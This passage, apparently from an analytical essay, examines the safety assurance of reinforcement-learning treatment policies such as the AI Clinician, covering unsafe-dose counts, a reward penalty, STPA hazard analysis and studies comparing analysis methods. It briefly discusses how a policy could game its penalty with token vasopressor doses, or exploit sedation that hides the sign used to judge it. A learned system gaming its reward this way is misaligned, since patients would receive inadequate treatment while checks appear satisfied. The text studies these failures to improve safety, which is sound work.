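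Still, this isn't a documented case of SHARD predicting an unnoticed fault. The word "incorrect" could prompt someone to ask about two consecutive doses, but only if they already knew that abrupt changes are dangerous. Jia lists clinical knowledge as essential to the method. The case does show that one well-chosen clinical question can reveal a fault that isn't apparent from a policy's estimated value.

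### Four dangerous decisions

The analysis of the AI Clinician used a broader method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system, turn them into requirements for the machine-learning component, and collect evidence that the component meets them. The method covers the model's data, training, testing and use, and engineers can return to an earlier stage in response to evidence from a later one.

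According to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski, Jia noticed that the AI Clinician had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous recommendations. Intensive-care doctors on the team then chose scenarios in which a dose would be clearly too high or too low. These doctors included Komorowski and Anthony Gordon, who had helped create the AI Clinician.

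*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) reports four scenarios, although the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, a project page, mentions five. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs more fluid. Pressures are in mm Hg:

| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
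|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 L of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The team compared the doctors' recorded decisions with what the AI Clinician would have recommended for the same patients at the same moments. They did the same for a version retrained to avoid the four unsafe decisions:

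| | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained version | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The original policy did better than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, withholding fluid when both pressures were low, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Jeter and colleagues had described one patient whose low blood pressure went untreated under a policy from their own replication. The 2022 team counted such decisions for the AI Clinician itself and found that it left very low blood pressure untreated less often than the doctors had, which complicates the case against it.

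The policy still very often gave little or no treatment for a MAP below 55. According to the published totals, it made 20,079 unsafe decisions across all four scenarios. In the other three scenarios together, clinicians made 6,859 unsafe decisions, and the policy's rate was no higher than theirs in any of them. At least 13,220 of the policy's unsafe decisions (20,079 − 6,859) must therefore have involved little or no treatment for a MAP below 55, which is 45% of the times this condition occurred. The critics had identified a real pattern, although the doctors' record was worse.

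#### How many of the decisions were really unsafe

The doctors' figure of 53.7% is surprisingly high for a decision that the blog post calls "unquestionably dangerous". To find out why, the team trained a model to predict when doctors would make each unsafe decision. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation. The team suggests doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

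Doctors may also have had good reasons, not shown in the records, for decisions counted as unsafe. The team gives the example of patients with bleeding around the brain and spasm of its arteries, who may need unusually high blood pressure. The team also accepts that some patients near the end of life remained in the data despite the exclusion rule. Those patients raise the doctors' count of unsafe decisions and distort what the policy learns. If doctors often used information that the policy lacked, the comparison makes them look worse than they were.

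The statistical tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are, because they treat every decision as independent even though decisions about the same patient are closely related. The team seems to have used hourly decisions, since 984,269 decisions across the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions is about 58 per admission, four times the average of 14.4 four-hour windows in the original data. If so, a patient whose MAP stayed at 50 for ten hours could count as ten separate cases.

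The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the overall figure. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one of the numbers may be wrong. If 22,489 is correct, the original AI Clinician made 11% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, rather than 7%.

The main counts also miss less extreme undertreatment, such as leaving a patient untreated at a MAP of 60 when the usual target is 65, though the team did repeat the comparison with a range of blood-pressure limits. None of the scenarios compares one dose with the next, even though Jia also took part in this study. A policy could jump between no vasopressor and the highest dose without making any of the four unsafe decisions, as long as the patient's blood pressure stayed in the middle range.

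### A penalty instead of a rule

To make the AI Clinician safer, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training data matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, so one penalty lowers the expected reward as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in the risk of death.

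The retrained policy made only 6% fewer unsafe decisions than the original. By the same reasoning as before, it probably still recommended little or no treatment at least 41% of the time when MAP was below 55.

Clustering may explain why the penalty had so little effect. The original AI Clinician recommends one dose combination for everyone in a cluster, and the retrained version probably does too. Suppose one in ten patients in a cluster has a MAP below 55. Withholding treatment from the whole cluster incurs an average penalty of only 3 points, equivalent to a 1.5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. A small error in the estimated benefit of treatment could outweigh that penalty.

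A fixed rule could check each patient's actual blood pressure before the system displayed its advice. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes safety constraints that block or correct a dangerous action, and McDermid and Jia suggest a separate monitor for systems that can't easily learn such a constraint. A fixed rule would address Jia's original concern more directly than a penalty. Its designers would have to decide what the system should recommend when the rule blocks its advice, and doctors would need to be able to override the rule for patients with unusual needs.

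The penalty also has a loophole, because the scenario for untreated low pressure counts any vasopressor dose as treatment. A policy can avoid the penalty by recommending a tiny dose for a patient with a MAP of 45 who needs far more. The retrained policy recommended more low doses of vasopressor. The team thinks this was probably an attempt to correct untreated low pressure, and low doses may have been right for many patients. But a policy exploiting the loophole would also recommend more low doses, so the team would need to check whether the doses were large enough.

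Repeated penalties could also outweigh the reward for survival. If the decisions were hourly, a survivor with seven unsafe decisions would have a total reward of 100 − 210 = −110 before discounting, which is worse than the −100 for a patient who died without any unsafe decisions. Such cases may be rare, but they show why trial and error is a poor way to set the penalty.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The published AI Clinician used policy iteration, but the team retrained it with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each dose directly from recorded stays. The change of method may have contributed to the improvement, unless the team also relearned the original policy with Q-learning for this comparison.

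#### Values of 0, 99.5 and 90

The team also estimated the value of each policy, scoring the clinicians at 0, the original AI Clinician at 99.5 and the retrained version at 90. It concluded that the safety changes hardly reduced performance.

These numbers can't support that conclusion. Only the retrained policy's score includes the new penalties, as the team acknowledges, so the 9.5-point gap combines the penalties for unsafe decisions with any change in survival.

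The scores are also implausible as measures of survival. Without discounting, a score of 99.5 would mean that only 0.25% of patients died, while the clinicians' score of 0 would mean that half did. In the original MIMIC-III cohort, 22.5% of patients died, which corresponds to a score of 55.

The counts of unsafe decisions are better evidence. They require a judgement about which doses are dangerous, but they don't depend on guessing what would have happened to patients under another treatment.

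### What the team left out, and what the standards asked for

The four scenarios cover only overdosing or underdosing of two drugs. The team lists other dangers a finished system would need to address, such as giving large volumes of fluid to patients with heart failure, fluid in the lungs or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The team could also only include hazards they could recognise in past records. They didn't examine whether patients did worse after the decisions labelled unsafe, because that would have raised the usual problems of off-policy evaluation.

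The project did not cover two stages of AMLAS. One was data management, which includes checking that the data are accurate, complete and balanced. The team instead referred readers to the original AI Clinician paper. This is a serious gap, because mistimed readings and the inclusion of patients whose doctors had stopped treatment are both problems with the data. The other stage was testing the system in use, which the University of York post describes as the next step, in a simulated intensive-care room.

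Jia's thesis compares the earlier SHARD analysis with the medical-device standards of 2021. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, called for manufacturers to identify hazards in normal use, under fault conditions and from human error. Under its companion guidance, ISO 24971, the results should inform the design, and design changes should not create new hazards. Jia argues that the workflow analysis and repeated testing meet these demands, but concedes that the case study followed only one major hazard. The case study therefore can't rule out that smoother dosing made another hazard worse, such as a delay in reaching an adequate dose.

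In England, the National Health Service's clinical safety standards also required a safety case for health IT systems. Jia and colleagues considered these standards poorly suited to machine learning because they were based on the assumption that people had written the software's behaviour explicitly. With ordinary software, engineers can trace a dangerous dose to an instruction and correct that instruction. A learned policy may have no such instruction, so evidence of its safety has to come largely from testing what it recommends.

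Many standards also require manufacturers to weigh a device's benefits against its risks. The thesis uses the two policies' estimated values as the measure of benefit, and treats the smoother policy's lower value as a loss of benefit in exchange for greater safety. If much of that loss isn't real, a manufacturer using the same figures might keep a dangerous policy to preserve a benefit that doesn't exist.

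## Would a hazard analysis done beforehand have flagged each behaviour?

The York teams analysed policies that already existed, so their work can't show what an earlier analysis would have found. To find out, researchers could analyse a policy from its design alone and compare the results with the behaviours documented later. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is well suited to this. It treats accidents as failures of control and feedback. According to the *STPA Primer*, it covers accidents in which no component fails and the harm comes from a design flaw or an unsafe interaction. A policy that recommends a dangerous dose fits this description, because the recommendation results from its training and not from a malfunction.

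Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, then search it for unsafe control actions. Finally, they look for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could cause each unsafe action, and write safety requirements to prevent them.

### A worked analysis for a vasopressor policy

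Take a policy that recommends a vasopressor dose every four hours from a patient's charted readings. Two losses matter most: death or organ damage from poor blood flow, and injury from the drug itself. Three hazards can lead to them:

- H1: the patient's blood pressure stays too low to supply the organs.
- H2: the patient receives more vasopressor than they need.
- H3: the patient's blood pressure rises or falls suddenly.

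The control diagram has four main parts: the policy, the clinician, the pump and the patient. Control actions run down it and feedback runs back up:

| Link | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to clinician | Recommended dose | None, unless clinicians record why they refused it |
| Clinician to pump | Infusion rate | Current rate and alarms |
| Pump to patient | The drug | None |
| Clinician to patient | Other treatments | Monitor readings, appearance, the family's wishes |
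| Patient to policy | None directly | Charted readings, averaged over four hours |

The policy may not belong at the top of the diagram, since the clinician can refuse its advice. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) faced the same question in *From Silos to Systems*, when they applied STPA to a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies. They drew one diagram with the doctor on top, free to ignore the alarms, and another with the system on top, for hospitals that require doctors to use it. Putting the policy on top is the more cautious choice here, because doctors in the simulation study let some unsafe advice through.

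STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the policy's recommendation, they give this table:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No vasopressor for a patient with a MAP of 50 mm Hg | H1 |
| Given when harmful, or in the wrong amount | A strong dose for a patient who is recovering without the drug | H2 |
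| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | No recommendation to start until three hours after the pressure collapses | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | From the highest dose to none in one step | H3 |

Doing a hazard analysis well depends mostly on describing the context of each action. Giving no vasopressor is right for most patients in intensive care but dangerous for a few, so the analyst needs to include the patient's blood pressure to specify when it is a hazard.

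To explain each unsafe action, analysts examine the controller's feedback, its process model (its picture of the patient) and its control algorithm (how it chooses an action). In a policy built like the AI Clinician, the picture of the patient is a cluster number and the algorithm is a list of 750 dose combinations. Several flaws are visible from the diagram:

- If the policy's inputs leave out the current infusion rate, it has no way to taper the dose.
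- A four-hour average can hide an hour of very low pressure.
- The clinician knows when a family has chosen comfort care, but the policy doesn't.

All of these are cases of missing or poor feedback, which STPA analysts routinely look for. But from this diagram, they could explain why the list contains a bad dose for a particular cluster only as an "inadequate control algorithm", because the full explanation lies in the patient records and the training.

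### Bringing data and training into the diagram

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems. Their table shows that only two modelled the development process as well as the system in use. They proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers inside a neural network.

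One hazard analysis covered an automatic braking system trained by reinforcement learning and included the developers in its diagram as controllers. Its list of unsafe control actions included an incomplete reward function, badly chosen training settings, and a gap between the estimated and true value of an action. That gap is the error that makes a dose look best when the six patients who received it happened to do well.

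However, some of their proposed remedies don't transfer to medicine. One is to try more actions during training. A braking system can do this in simulation, but a policy learned from past records can't try new actions on patients. An analyst could therefore identify the right problem and still choose a remedy that doesn't apply.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially", although DeepSTPA takes longer. They were comparing their own method with an earlier analysis by other researchers, and they didn't check either list of hazards against faults that a braking system had shown. They also say that the original STPA can't identify unsafe actions by developers. This seems too strong, because Rismani and colleagues found such actions using the ordinary steps after drawing the system boundary around development.

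One of their cases was a reinforcement-learning controller for an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin automatically. They analysed the device in use and the design of the algorithm separately. For the device in use, they listed 17 unsafe control actions, such as a dose that is too large or too late, and seven loss scenarios. Most of the scenarios concerned faulty sensors, pumps or timing. They also listed "improper design of the reward function", but did not indicate what might be wrong with it.

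Analysing the design gave more specific results. The developer was now the controller, and the control actions included writing the reward, choosing the patient readings and building the training simulation. One scenario was a reward that favours quick falls in glucose over long-term health. Another was leaving out important physiological readings. Both resemble faults in the sepsis, ventilation and sedation policies.

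Their analysis of the warning system for premature babies came even closer to the timing and charting problems. One hazard in data preparation was a training set with features that exist only because doctors already suspected sepsis. The unsafe actions in model development included label leakage, in which the training inputs reveal the answer.

These examples show that the method can include such causes, but not that it would lead an uninformed analyst to them. For the warning system, Rismani and colleagues worked from a published article and conversations with the system's developers, who may already have known about the problem. They checked their results against the literature and expert opinion, not against mistakes the trained models had made. Their insulin controller learned in simulation, so confounding in doctors' past decisions didn't come up.

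### Verdicts on six behaviours

The table gives the likely results if the analysts had worked with intensive-care doctors and included data preparation and training:

| Behaviour | Would they list the unsafe action? | Would they find the cause? | Would the design change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreating the sickest | Yes | Partly | Probably, but perhaps not enough |
| Rare high doses | Yes | Yes, if they examine training | Only if they set a numerical limit |
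| Misaligned time | Only its effects | Yes, if they examine data preparation | Probably |
| Dose jumps | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Intubation as the only action | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Sedation that hides the sign | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

A hazard analysis would find untreated low blood pressure more easily than any other unsafe action, but its cause is much harder to find. It would help to draw a second control loop for the doctors who treated the patients in the records. Those doctors could see how a patient looked and hear what the family wanted, so the diagram would show that their doses depended on information the policy lacks. This information causes confounding only if it is also related to survival. A statistician would see that confounding could make the drug look harmful, but the diagram doesn't show the direction of the error.

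The analysis would probably have led to a count of recommendations by severity and a fixed rule for very low blood pressure, but it might not have solved the problem. When the AI Clinician's developers later penalised four unsafe decisions, including this one, unsafe decisions fell by only 6%.

For rare high doses, an analyst who treats "permit this dose in this state" as a developer's control action would soon ask how many patients had received it. But the AI Clinician's developers had already excluded doses used five times or fewer. A requirement for "enough patients" would have changed nothing, because they could have said they met it.

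A numerical requirement would have been harder to satisfy. Suppose the team had permitted a dose only if the 95% interval for its survival rate stayed above 90%, in a state where 92% survive with the usual treatment. Even with no deaths, a dose would then need about 36 recorded uses, since $0.9^{36}\approx 0.023$, so six would not be enough. This simple calculation comes from statistics, and STPA only prompts someone to do it.

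Misaligned time can make recommendations wrong in many ways, so analysts have no single dangerous action to look for and would have to find the cause instead. If the diagram includes data preparation, pairing a dose with a patient's readings is a control action, and "in the wrong order" is one of the standard prompts. Asking whether any of the readings were taken after the dose would then reveal the error.

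Yet even the researchers who exposed this error in 2026 had made it in some of their own papers, so expertise alone was evidently not enough to prevent it. Nobody has tested whether the hazard-analysis prompt would have been enough. Analysts would also have to repeat the analysis on the corrected design, because the usual correction, a one-window shift, creates its own hazard.

STPA seems strongest on dose jumps. One of its four kinds of unsafe action, "stopped too soon", leads fairly directly to a sudden stop, and the diagram shows the cause when the policy receives no feedback about the current dose. Analysts would naturally require that feedback and a limit on how much the dose can change per step, which is close to the repair Jia and colleagues made after measuring the jumps. A doctor might still have to point out the danger, because the four kinds describe one action at a time and a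 jump involves two doses.

The intubation policy needs its own diagram, in which the policy has one control action while doctors also give fluids and vasopressors, so the missing treatments are easy to see. A team would again need some statistics to explain why leaving them out leads to too many intubations, but it could add them, as Gottesman and colleagues did, without that explanation.

Sedation changes the feedback used to judge it. An analyst checking the quality of each feedback signal should notice this before training and ask for a second measurement, such as an EEG for seizures. However, STPA does not help set the penalty for oversedation. It's also uncertain whether the warning would have been right, because no published sedation policy has clearly learned to exploit this effect.

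### Hindsight

Such tables are easy to fill in when the answers are already known. A data-preparation team makes dozens of choices about units, missing values, time windows and exclusions, and only someone who has read about misalignment would go straight to how doses are paired with readings. An analyst without that knowledge might spend the time checking for wrong units, find nothing and stop.

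A real hazard analysis might leave out a lot. The published safety analysis of the AI Clinician, for example, covered neither data preparation nor abrupt dose changes. A fair test therefore needs analysts who don't know what went wrong.

Researchers rarely test whether a hazard analysis identified the problems that later occurred. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identify with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but notes that researchers often just compare one analysis method with another.

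#### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each component could fail and works forward to the consequences.

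They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven and asked them to identify safety requirements for software. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training per method and two hours for each task, and they didn't know the hypotheses.

| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
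|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time, minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Students produced about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and took 23% more time. Rotating the groups was sensible because it kept one strong group or one easy system from deciding the result. But there were only nine group reports, three per method, and the students had little experience with safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had also built software for carrying out STPA, so they weren't neutral.

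A bigger problem is that recall in this experiment is the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total found with all three, not by the number of known faults. The three percentages add up to 100%, so each appears to be that method's share of everything the students wrote down. If several groups had found the same requirement and the total counted it once, the percentages would add up to more than 100%. A method that leads people to write longer lists will score well on this measure even if the extra items are unimportant. The experiment supports using STPA to generate ideas, but doesn't show that it predicts real failures.

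#### A dropped screw at a nuclear plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, used real faults. Its engineers gave an unusually frank account of the work to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recorded in the transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

In one case, a communication module failed in the control system for a power plant's cooling-water pumps. Technicians opened the cabinet to replace the module and dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane, the board that connects the modules. This disabled the other communication module and cut off half of the control system. Valves closed automatically when they lost their signal, and the plant lost two of the pumps it needed and shut down.

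Engineers with about 30 years' experience of FMEA left a backplane failure out of their analysis of this system. "We could have, we should have and we would have, but we didn't," one of them told the committee. A fault tree then showed that losing two communication modules could stop the pumps. The team found the backplane failure using HAZOP, the chemical-industry method that SHARD is based on, after a trained facilitator led them through its guide words at least twice.

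HAZOP's success is encouraging for structured prompts, since the engineers' experience hadn't been enough. But by then the team knew which fault the plant had reported and was checking whether another method would find it. They had also studied the system with two other methods. Practice and knowing the answer may therefore have helped HAZOP succeed, so FMEA's failure is the more convincing result.

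EPRI also compared methods on a system that injects cooling water into a reactor at high pressure. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe this as a "blind study to test multiple methods", with the aim of finding which can identify the accident. Hiding the accident from the analysts is the right design because it removes the main advantage of hindsight. At the 2013 meeting, EPRI's Bruce Geddes said that STPA had revealed a problem in one of the team's examples that traditional methods had missed. But success on one accident is weak evidence of how many other faults a method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

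EPRI didn't conclude that STPA could replace the other methods. According to the NRC's account of a later presentation, no single method was sufficient, and analysts had to combine several. The same probably holds for treatment policies, where confounding and small samples also call for statistical checks.

#### How much depends on the analyst

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who had just learned STPA found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The evidence comes from training workshops without a comparison group, and John Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The flaws may still be genuine, but we can't tell from the workshops whether the same people would have found them using another method with similar coaching.

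The staff worried that results depend on the analysts' competence, and said the NRC had no criteria for judging it. In a small example from the 2013 meeting, a committee member noticed that EPRI's list of pump and valve failures left out valves opening when they shouldn't. EPRI replied that its fault tree included this failure, but couldn't explain why the list didn't. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and comparing their lists.

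Research on human error in nuclear plants is a better model for testing predictions. In an international study that the NRC describes, teams used different methods to predict how plant crews would perform a set of tasks in a simulator, and independent experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. In a later US study, also reported by the NRC, several teams used each method, which helped to separate the method's effect from the team's skill.

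Researchers could test hazard analysis of treatment policies in much the same way. They could train several policies, measure their behaviour privately and give teams only the design documents. Independent judges would then score each team's list of predicted faults. Some policies should lack the known faults, so that a team couldn't do well just by listing every fault it had read about.

### Finding hazards by testing a trained policy

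Another approach is to use experiments to find the causes that analysts can't work out from a diagram. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that a neural network, unlike an ordinary control system, can't be divided into parts with separate functions. They therefore divide the task into phases, list unsafe actions for each phase, and disturb the trained policy to see when those actions occur.

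They demonstrated this on a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. One unsafe action was failing to steer around an obstacle strongly enough. They tested the drone on a single tree in increasing wind:

| Wind speed, metres per second | Flights that avoided the tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. With one tree and no wind, the drone avoided the tree in all 20 flights but sometimes came closer than the minimum distance, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

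The results don't support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second when the obstacles resembled those in training. The drone had broken their distance rule in still air, and a perfect record in 20 flights is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. They changed the reward and added wind to the training, but didn't report whether the new version flew better. They acknowledge that testing can miss rare failures and that a simulator may differ from the real world.

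Several of these tests would be easy to adapt for a vasopressor policy, because analysts can generate thousands of recommendations from it without treating anyone. They could lower a recorded patient's blood pressure, change the previous dose or add signs of organ failure, then count how often the unsafe actions in their table appear. Ren and Liao's lactate test was an experiment of this kind. Analysts could also look for timing errors by feeding in readings as they would arrive on a ward, with a sudden fall in blood pressure halfway through a window, and measuring how long the policy takes to recommend treatment.

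The drone's simulator also shows whether the drone hits the tree. No equally reliable simulator exists for septic patients, so these tests can show that a policy recommends an unsafe action but not how many patients would die as a result. The tests also start after training, but this is less of a drawback for an offline policy because the team can still retrain or abandon it before any patient is exposed to it.

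### Lists that don't rank the dangers

A common objection to hazard analysis is that it produces more warnings than anyone can act on. For the premature-baby warning system, Rismani and colleagues listed 33 unsafe control actions across data preparation, model development and clinical use. According to their guideline, it is usually easy to find two to five loss scenarios for each, which would give 66 to 165 in total. Confounding could be on the same list as a poorly anonymised record. The method doesn't rank the scenarios, so a team with limited time wouldn't know which to investigate first.

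Supporters reply that starting from losses already keeps the list shorter than starting from components would. EPRI's Ray Torok told the NRC's advisers that an FMEA of every component might run to 1,000 pages, while one focused on the dangers that matter might need 100. His numbers were guesses, but the reasoning is sound because most component failures never threaten a patient or a plant. STPA also links every unsafe action to a loss, so a team can start with the actions that could kill and set aside those that only waste time.

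Severity is only part of a ranking, though. Thomas and colleagues describe risk as what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. They say that STPA can help estimate likelihood, for example by uncovering hidden design flaws, but it doesn't produce a probability.

For treatment policies, much of the missing information is easy to get. Once a team has listed "from no vasopressor to the highest dose in one step" as a hazard, it can run the policy on past records and count how often this happens. Jia and colleagues found these jumps often enough to put the hazard near the top of any list. A team can count untreated low blood pressure and rarely used doses just as easily.

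Causes are harder to rank because they don't appear as recommendations, and nobody can count how much of a policy's undertreatment comes from confounding and how much from chance. But a team can change one thing at a time, such as shifting the doses, raising the minimum number of uses or adding a missing treatment, then retrain the policy and see which change alters the largest number of dangerous recommendations. This shows which design choices need attention first, although a large change doesn't prove that the new recommendations are better for patients.
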